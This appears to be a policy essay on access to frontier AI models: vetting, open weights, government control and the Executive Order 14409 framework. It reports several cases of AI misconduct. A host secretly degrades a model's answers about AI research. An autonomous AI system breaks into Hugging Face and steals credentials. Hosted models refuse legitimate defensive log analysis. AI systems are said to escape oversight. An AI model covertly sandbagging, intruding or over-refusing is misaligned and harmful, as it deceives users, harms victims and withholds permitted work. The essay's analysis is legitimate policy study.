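The left side is the expected harm and the right side is the expected benefit. For the request for a working exploit, suppose the harm from a malicious user would be 10,000 times the benefit from an honest one. This ratio is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one.

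If one in 1,000 anonymous users is malicious, the expected harm is 10 times B and the expected benefit is slightly less than B, so the developer should block the request. If only one in 100,000 vetted users is malicious, the expected harm falls to a tenth of B, and the developer should allow the same request. With these values for H and B, the break-even point is one malicious user in 10,001.

Vetting has to be good to get below that point. If one in 1,000 applicants is malicious, a check that stops 99% of them and admits every honest applicant leaves about one malicious user in 100,000. A check that stops only half of them leaves about one in 2,000, which is far too many. If one in 1,000 approved users is malicious, they are no safer than the anonymous public, and there is no longer a case for giving them the less restricted version. Applicants may also include a larger share of malicious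 people than the public does, since criminals have more reason than most people to apply.

Wybitul argues that vetting can only help honest users when a developer already blocks a request for everyone, because they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. He estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user. Vetting does burden users when a developer starts to demand proof for questions it used to answer, but he estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He acknowledges that some researchers live in countries without the certificates needed for vetting.

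The result depends heavily on the estimate of H. If the harm were only 100 times the benefit, the developer should allow the request from the anonymous public too. If it were a million times the benefit, even the vetted group with one malicious user in 100,000 should not have it. H and B should count only what the stronger model adds to existing tools, which changes as rivals catch up. Under the developers' proposal, the company that sells the model makes these estimates. It earns money from the honest users, while most of the harm from the malicious ones falls on other people.

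### The commercial objection

On a podcast in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for Mythos, as index.vn reported, and said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. A warning that a model can break into almost any system also advertises the model to every company that owns such systems. The developer can then decide which of those companies gets protection first.

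OpenAI was in a weak position to complain, because it restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders within weeks of the podcast. The restriction suggests that OpenAI also took the danger seriously, but it isn't independent evidence of the danger, because OpenAI has the same commercial interests as the first company.

Other facts give the objection some weight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing paperwork for a stock market listing, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's head of product management called the split release "the best product choice" for users, according to TechSpot. Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic’s AI plan could hollow out cyber* reported that some security workers on Reddit fear Anthropic will make their profession dependent on free tools and then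 raise the price. Anonymous comments cannot show how common that fear is, but a team that has built its work around Mythos would find it hard to stop using it.

A company can profit from a warning that is true. Booz Allen's account of what one analyst did in 12 days supports the claim that the model is unusually powerful, whatever Anthropic gained from saying so. Restricting access also costs Anthropic money, because it turns away customers who would pay for Mythos 5. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a developer to exaggerate a danger to impress investors, or to play one down because paying customers are tired of interruptions.

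Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in companies and gave two answers. First, publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others use it, so it does not make control democratic. Second, publishing may help the powerful most. He wrote that making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, because only the police have the legal authority to use them.

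His other answer was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and leave developers to carry them out. This defends hosting well but gives up much of the case for letting the developer decide. The remaining case is practical, because the developer knows the model best, sees how people use it, and can change a safeguard within days. An outside body could use the same information if the developer had to share it.

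### Covert limits on AI research

The public learned in June that a host can make a model's answers worse without users noticing. Fable 5 had a further safeguard for requests about building advanced AI, such as designing the systems that train large models. Fable 5 kept answering these requests but deliberately gave worse help without telling the user, rather than openly falling back to Opus 4.8.

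*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the methods Anthropic said it could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it ran, or adding a small set of extra weights that changed its behaviour. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, and researchers found it within hours of the launch on 9 June.

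Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to stop those most willing to break the ban. But it said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. This makes H in the rule above very uncertain, and the company estimating it would benefit from blocking the request.

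The policy drew fierce criticism, including from people who usually support safety measures. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs used safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who had written about the GPT-2 decision in 2019, objected that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for advanced AI research, so the leading company would keep advancing while it held others back. The system card supports his claim about internal use, describing extensive use of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own research.

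Anthropic apologised within about a day, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced its explanation. The company said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weak points, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, which let the company launch sooner. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and business customers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

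Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out that the restriction itself stayed in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether. *Behold Mythos!* found it reasonable to keep the full model from the public while security teams prepared, but objected to the limits on AI research even when users could see them. It compared those limits to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that competed with its own.

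Supporters of developer control can fairly say that the system corrected itself. Anthropic published what it was doing, critics objected, and the company changed a hosted product within days. But the objections and the change depended on that disclosure, because a researcher who gets a poor answer from a hosted model cannot tell whether the model failed or the company weakened it. Customers still have only Anthropic's word that it is not doing the same thing elsewhere. An outside auditor with access to the safeguards would give them more reason to believe it.

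## The case for open release

A researcher who has a model's weights can check the developer's account of how the model behaves instead of trusting it. The researcher can run the model on a computer the developer does not control, study its internal calculations, and make sure that no host is quietly making its answers worse. Supporters of open release want everyone to have this independence. They also make arguments about defence, privacy, competition and political power, though some of these support an unrestricted hosted model just as well as published weights.

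### Open weights or open access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, divides release into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness leaves the developer with less control and fewer ways to limit harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are both at the API level, because the levels depend on how people access a system, not how strictly the host filters their requests. Someone who dislikes the restrictions on Mythos 5 could therefore ask for downloadable weights or for the same hosted model with fewer filters.

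In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, defended downloadable models, including Chinese ones, and also said that Mythos "should be available as a service", as Franco reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*. Offering Mythos as a service would leave the weights with Anthropic. Huang argued that people can get open models whether or not Anthropic opens Mythos. Nvidia already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. In October Huang was still promoting open models on a tour of Europe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*.

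In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says he wants "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human ability, to reach everybody and not just a few institutions. Most of his plan concerns hosted products, such as free personal agents for billions of people. Open weights are a smaller part of it, and he promises to release "some" models.

On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta had earlier refused to publish the weights of its larger model Muse Spark, citing safety, but has now pledged to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future"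 in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), but in practice Meta decides model by model whether to publish weights.

Companies that signed Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and spoke of "keeping the frontier plural". Tom's Hardware reported that the signatories included the French developer Mistral, which publishes weights itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI joined a longer list of signatories on Microsoft's website. The signatures are weak evidence of support for publishing the most capable weights, because a company can oppose restrictions on other people's open models and still keep its own best model closed, as OpenAI does.

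Published weights also do little for people who cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which depends on whether people can use it. It examines access in terms of resourcing, usability and utility, which roughly means that a user needs enough computing power, enough skill, and a model that does the job. A small clinic with one computer might run Muse Glimmer but not a much larger open model, and its staff might get more from a free hosted service than from either. A security team with plenty of computers may find that the hosted model is easy to use but refuses the task.

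### Independent scrutiny

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that several kinds of research on AI safety and security require access to a model's weights. Safeguards on hosted models can also make research impossible. One team wanted to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech, and most closed models would have suppressed the answers it needed. Developers also regularly retire hosted models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments that used them. But researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their source need the training data as well as the weights, and most developers of open models do not publish that data.

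The July letter compares open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws. The comparison works better for finding problems than for fixing them. A programmer can read source code, correct a faulty line and send users the repair. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the developer usually has to train the model further and publish a new version. Honest users may switch to it, but a criminal who benefits from the problem will keep the old one.

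### Defenders without approved access

The best argument for open weights in 2026 came from a break-in at Hugging Face. In July, an autonomous AI system entered the company's computers through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first sent these to leading hosted models, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands.

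The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Using AI, they finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. A vetted account with a hosted model would also have helped with the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack.

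*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said two of its own models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had withheld the weights of both models, which did not protect Hugging Face. But the episode is not evidence about what criminals do with open models, and Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

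Nvidia and dozens of other companies drew a broader conclusion, writing on 27 July that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems would weaken defensive capacity", as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*. David Sacks, whom SiliconANGLE (2026) described as the White House AI and crypto adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. His point supports loosening the safeguards on hosted models at least as much as it supports releasing weights. Anthropic already intends Fable 5 to allow defensive work like Hugging Face's. If the hosts that refused Hugging Face also meant to allow such work, a more accurate classifier would have solved most of the company's problem.

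### Privacy and continuity

The credentials would have left the company even with a more accurate classifier. Hospitals and banks have a similar concern, because law or professional duty may limit where they can send records. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone, and no developer can require it to let that data be stored for 30 days.

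Zuckerberg promises something close to this in a hosted product, with a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. He compares it to WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service. But this mode would make it harder for Meta's staff to investigate misuse, even if automatic checks inside the private system flagged it. Some of the privacy that advocates want therefore limits monitoring even when the developer keeps the weights.

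Whether users can keep using a model depends more directly on who holds it. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, its customers could only wait or switch to something else. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer gets into a dispute with a government, goes bankrupt, or retires the product. The owner has to maintain it, and it falls behind newer models. But a hospital that has built a procedure around one model may still be better off with an older version that works than with a newer one that somebody else can switch off.

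### Competition and concentrated power

Open weights let many companies sell access to the same model, which tends to lower prices. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*. That is less than a third of Fable 5's price. Publishing the weights has not stopped Moonshot from selling hosted access to Kimi K3.

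Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights can reduce society's dependence on a single design. They compare AI to computer processors, where the Meltdown and Spectre flaws put huge numbers of machines at risk because so many used Intel or ARM-based chips. Huang makes the same argument about closed AI, warning of "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". However, developers using open models still depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, including Nvidia. Huang has said that wider use of open models would sell more Nvidia computers, as ITPro reported in *‘These Chinese models are excellent’*. His interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

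Open models may also depend partly on the closed models they compete with. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. Huang and Zuckerberg both defend distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, in principle. Zuckerberg argues that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. If open models depend on distillation, better protection of hosted models would slow their development, and the open alternative would be less dependable than its supporters suggest.

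Zuckerberg's main argument is about power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He writes that "the long term answer isn't to withhold capabilities".

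Opposing lawyers argue one case in front of a judge, but attackers and defenders have unequal tasks. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, and a hospital may take weeks to install a repair that an attacker can study in an afternoon. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win because they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, with engineers to help repair critical systems before release. This would give selected defenders a head start, which is also the purpose of Project Glasswing. He differs from Anthropic mainly in refusing to make the public wait.

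Zuckerberg's product plan also does less than his argument requires, because Meta could still change or withdraw a powerful hosted agent that it gave to everyone. He partly accepts this problem. He writes that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he plans to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. Only publishing a model's weights would put it beyond Meta's control, and that would end the directors' control as well.

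### The marginal-risk test

A fair objection to open release has to show that the release makes things worse than they already are. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk. In simple terms,

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The risk of misuse without the release is rarely zero, because people can already misuse search engines, ordinary software, older open models and hosted models with imperfect safeguards. To apply the six-step test to cybersecurity, suppose Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5 at the end of July 2026, just after Moonshot published Kimi K3's.

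1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they can afford. Take a criminal group that can rent powerful computers but has few experts, and wants working exploits. This is a worse threat than the one Kapoor and colleagues analysed in 2024, which was automated searching for flaws. As Willison notes, a model that can act on flaws is much more dangerous than one that only discovers them.
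2. Establish the existing risk. The group already has free hacking toolkits and programs that feed unusual input to software until it crashes. It can also download Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third for general ability, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws. Glasswing members have also been searching important software with Mythos for months.
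4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. Mythos's Windows exploit and the break-in at Hugging Face show that capable models can now do serious damage, but neither measures how much more damage the group could do with Mythos 5 than with Kimi K3.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Every software company could scan its products with Mythos 5 on the day of release, but the criminals could start that day too. Because repairs take time, the criminals would have the advantage at first.
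6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not face a dramatic shift in favour of attackers as models improved. Publishing the best available model would break the first assumption, because attackers would have the same tool.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from automated searches for flaws was low. That conclusion does not apply to Mythos 5, because the task has changed and at least one of the assumptions would fail. It may still hold for Muse Glimmer, since criminals gain little from a small model when they can download a much stronger one. Whether it holds therefore depends on how close the best open model already is to the one being released. Official tests may not supply the missing evidence, because the Trump administration told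 developers in August that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests, as The Straits Times reported in *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

Each release in a series can also pass the test even if the releases together create a large risk. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous level, the total increase would be about 63%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of. The test is more useful for exposing weak arguments about danger than for deciding whether to release a model.

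### Releases that nobody can undo

On biological weapons, Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. A company that hosts its model can adjust by tightening a classifier. Unforeseen dangers matter more when a developer publishes weights, because that decision is permanent and the developer can change only its next release.

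Hosting is not fully reversible either, since somebody may leak or steal the weights, but a possible leak is still better than certain publication. Another reply is that recalling one model achieves nothing when others like it are already public. Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee seemed to lean this way after meeting Huang in July, doubting that anyone could reverse the spread of open models. That reply works for a model that merely matches existing open ones, but not for the first model to offer a new dangerous ability, which is also the kind that developers most want to restrict.

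A developer can compromise by hosting a model first, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Seger and colleagues recommended a similar approach for the most capable systems, with staged or gated access that keeps many of the benefits of open source. Meta is following roughly this path with Muse Spark. But months of hosted use cannot reveal everything people might do with the weights after further training.

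The other main objection is that users can run an open model without safeguards. Huang recommends open models partly because a company can "guardrail it as you desire", but a criminal can use the same freedom to have no guardrails. Supporters reply that hosted safeguards fail too, so critics should compare open models with hosted models as they work in practice. Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody should assume a closed release is safe. They also found that open release had already caused clear harm in one area, where people had adapted open image models to make sexual pictures of real individuals without their consent. The tools for this run on ordinary computers and even phones. Nobody can withdraw them, although social media companies can remove the pictures and governments can punish people who share them.

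### What each arrangement can offer

Open weights and tiered hosting meet different needs, and an unrestricted hosted model lacks some advantages of both.

| Need | Open weights | One hosted version for everyone | Tiered hosted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model after the developer withdraws it | Yes | No | No |
| Process sensitive data without sending it to a host | Yes | No | No |
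| Study the weights without permission | Yes | No | No |
| Give a hospital's security team an exploit but refuse a stranger | No | No | Yes |
| Tighten safeguards for every user at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off somebody who misuses the model | No | Yes | Yes |

An organisation can use both closed and open models. The hospital from the earlier examples could test its defences with a vetted hosted model and keep an open-weight model ready for an emergency. Developers can also combine the two approaches by restricting their newest model and publishing the weights of a smaller or older one, and Huang has written that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. The combination is not stable, though, because each open model that comes closer to Mythos 5 gives defenders a better tool of their own and leaves Anthropic with less to protect by vetting its customers.

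## The case for government control of the most capable version

Anthropic decides who gets Mythos 5, and Meta decides whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark. Supporters of government control object to both arrangements because the worst consequences of the company's choice would fall on people who are not its customers. They disagree about the remedy. Trump administration officials defend the voluntary system the president created in June 2026, while many legislators and campaign groups want Congress to pass a binding law.

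### Why access might be a public decision

Developers earn money from honest customers, so they have a reason to underestimate the harm from malicious ones. A government has to answer to the people harmed, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals shut down, so supporters of government control trust it more to weigh that harm.

In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations joined the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in a letter to Senate leaders. They cited incidents over the summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight. ARI (2026) wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signatories wanted mandatory standards and independent audits, but they did not ask for officials to choose each developer's customers.

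Governments also have information that developers lack. US agencies know about foreign states' plans for espionage and sabotage and about the industries that criminal gangs are targeting, as Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out. Officials can use this knowledge to tell companies which flaws to fix first. In principle, they could also recognise a hostile state's front company applying for a restricted model, where a developer's identity check might find only a properly registered business.

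A developer cannot make anyone install a patch. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to do so, and bank regulators already work with the banks they supervise. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told Congress in December that the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector on finding and patching flaws. The work is urgent. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026) reported that five intelligence agencies warned in June that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop.

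Some officials describe the problem in military terms. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a White House announcement (2026) that the government was "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain". A model that can break into most computers resembles a weapon, and few people think an arms manufacturer should decide alone who may buy its products. If the National Security Agency (NSA) uses Mythos to attack other countries, as the Financial Times reported, supporters of government control can argue that the decision belongs with people voters can remove.

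Not all of these arguments support government control over access. Anthropic could still choose its own customers if intelligence agencies warned it about suspicious applicants and CISA ordered repairs. The case for taking that choice away depends mainly on the company's financial interest and the comparison with weapons.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. This one gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

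The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access, on terms that protect its trade secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

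A developer can decline to hand over its model, but the model can still be given the label without the developer's consent. Breaking Defense (2026) explained that the NSA makes its own assessment and might not tell the developer the result.

Under its final clause, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore did not stop the government from using export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later.

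The order gives officials access to a covered model up to 30 days before selected defenders get it. It sets no date for public release, although many summaries describe the 30 days as a waiting period before that release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, officials would get it on 1 September at the earliest. The developer could then open the model to the public on 2 October, in December or never. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the window correctly at first, but later says agencies would examine models "before public release".

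The May draft may have given officials more time. The blog asapdba reposted a news report that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account at a Senate hearing the day after the signing. He said the only change was to the deadline for creating a clearinghouse for software flaws, which had gone from 90 days to 30. Senator Mark Warner said the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent and Warner may have seen different drafts, or one of these accounts may be wrong about which deadline changed.

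The order has no separate rules for versions of the same model. The NSA's decision on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore depend on whether it tests their shared model with or without safeguards. Testing without safeguards would show what an attacker could do after a jailbreak, but it could also lead the NSA to label a version that Anthropic built for the public as "covered".

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

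The government launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline, and named it Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it with help from the NSA and CISA. Taking part is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

Suppose a bank uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in software that hospitals also use. The bank can report it through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's reporting system. AI tools help analyse and rank the reports before human analysts receive them. The analysts can then contact the software's maker privately and arrange a repair before attackers learn of the flaw. Gold Eagle's other tasks include removing duplicate reports, stopping several teams from scanning the same software, and telling hospitals which repairs to install first.

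Security specialists supported the last of these tasks most. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a flaw and explaining what to do was "a really important role for the government". Katie Moussouris, who specializes in how researchers report flaws, saw value in checking reports before they reach the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. But she noted that researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they want.

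Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, told the same publication that the private sector was already doing a great job. He also wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had assigned to raise awareness of flaws before the administration cut its staff, so his complaint is partly about putting the Treasury in charge. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects more broadly that a state-run clearinghouse gives officials a view into companies' algorithms and weights. It prefers Project Glasswing's decentralised approach, although Anthropic itself says the project has not yet done enough.

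Even a good central list of repairs will not suit every organisation. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency cannot always make repairs in the same order. A hospital might have to postpone an urgent repair because installing it would interrupt patient care. Gold Eagle can avoid this problem by supplying information about threats and letting each organisation decide what to repair first.

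Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Cybersecurity Dive noted that Gold Eagle relies on a law that protects companies when they share such information. In February, Congress extended that law only to the end of September. A permanent extension would help but would require Congress to act.

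A collection of unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target for attackers. In November, an intruder gained access to some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the unit took some of them offline. The incident reflects poorly on the department leading the clearinghouse, but it does not show that VINCE is insecure, because the university runs that system separately.

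The White House said in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no figures. Nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped without a record of how long repairs took before it began. Even if it succeeds, that would not settle who should choose the users of Mythos 5, because the clearinghouse can accept reports from users no matter who chooses them.

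### Four degrees of control

"Government control" can mean any of four powers over who uses a model. Executive Order 14409 provides for the first two in the table, and only with the developer's consent.

| Degree of control | What officials do | Benefit claimed | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early testing | Examine the model before trusted partners receive it | Discover dangerous abilities while there is still time to prepare | Executive Order 14409 |
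| A say over partners | Help choose the first outside users | Give the head start to defenders whom the public depends on | Executive Order 14409 |
| Approval of each customer | Clear or reject named organisations | Use secret intelligence to keep out dangerous users | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview |
| A ban on foreign users | Exclude people because of their nationality | Deny the model to rival states and those who work for them | The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

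Early testing interferes least with customers, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed a federal standards agency to examine major new models before and after public release. The extra benefit of the order would be review by agencies that know what foreign hackers can already do and can compare a new model's abilities with theirs. But the Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

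A government with a say over who gets access could include organisations that a developer would overlook. Anthropic has a commercial reason to start with large customers, while Trump's order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. With government involvement, the hospital from the earlier examples might therefore get the restricted version sooner, though it might also have to wait behind an organisation with better political connections.

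If the government had to approve each customer, the hospital would have to wait for clearance even if the developer already trusted it. The delay is worthwhile only if officials catch malicious applicants whom the developer would have approved. The best example is a company that has hidden its links to a foreign intelligence service. Government approval would not stop an ordinary criminal who had stolen a hospital employee's account, because he would be using the approved hospital's access.

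A ban on foreign users is quick to announce because it requires no judgement about individual applicants. But it uses nationality to estimate how likely a user is to be malicious, so an American criminal would remain eligible while a Canadian hospital would lose access. The ban makes more sense if the main danger is a rival government that can recruit or pressure its citizens than if it is ordinary crime.

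### Legislators who want a binding law

At the June hearing, Warner told Bessent that relying on "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". Warner's objection is strongest in the case of a developer in a hurry, which can decline to take part. The companies most willing to share their models may be the ones that need the least supervision.

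Legislators had worried about this gap before the order. An earlier Senate bill, on GovInfo, cites 2023 testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before a powerful model could reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

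The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the fine for violations as at least $1 million a day. Developers can check for themselves whether a model exceeds that threshold, which they could not do with a classified benchmark. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that found a way to train a skilled hacking model with less computing could stay below the limit, while a harmless model could exceed it.

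Newer proposals would let the government stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company can fully comply with such an order only if it hasn't released the model's weights.

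Senate negotiators also wanted to block unsafe models and give AI firms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws. The coalition behind the September letter wanted federal standards too, but urged Congress to let states go further. Supporters of statutory control therefore disagree about whether states should be able to add their own rules.

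Even Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that under a draft bill the company showed legislators in October, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

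Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, because the government forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge would let the company answer the government's evidence. But the high threshold might prevent officials from acting against a model that makes ordinary break-ins much more common without threatening an imminent catastrophe.

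The powers in these proposals mostly concern whether a model is safe enough to release or keep running, so a developer whose model passed could still choose who received the less restricted version. Legislators can therefore reject the administration's voluntary system as too weak without wanting officials to approve each customer.

### Biology and foreign models

The order's benchmark measures hacking ability but not the biological risks that also led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Brianna Rosen, a security researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges the focus on cybersecurity but supports the order because it "begins establishing the institutional foundations" that more capable models will require.

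Her reply is reasonable if the government extends the tests. PYMNTS reported that Senator Mark Kelly's bill already covers AI models that match human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, though its purpose is to protect those systems from attack. A biological benchmark would be harder to build than a cybersecurity one, because officials can safely try an exploit on a test computer but can't safely make a new virus to find out whether the model's design works. Early access would also provide less protection, since developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing software.

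Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a separate White House agreement on 29 September, promising internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These are voluntary promises by companies to supervise themselves, and they give the government no power over who can use a model's biological abilities.

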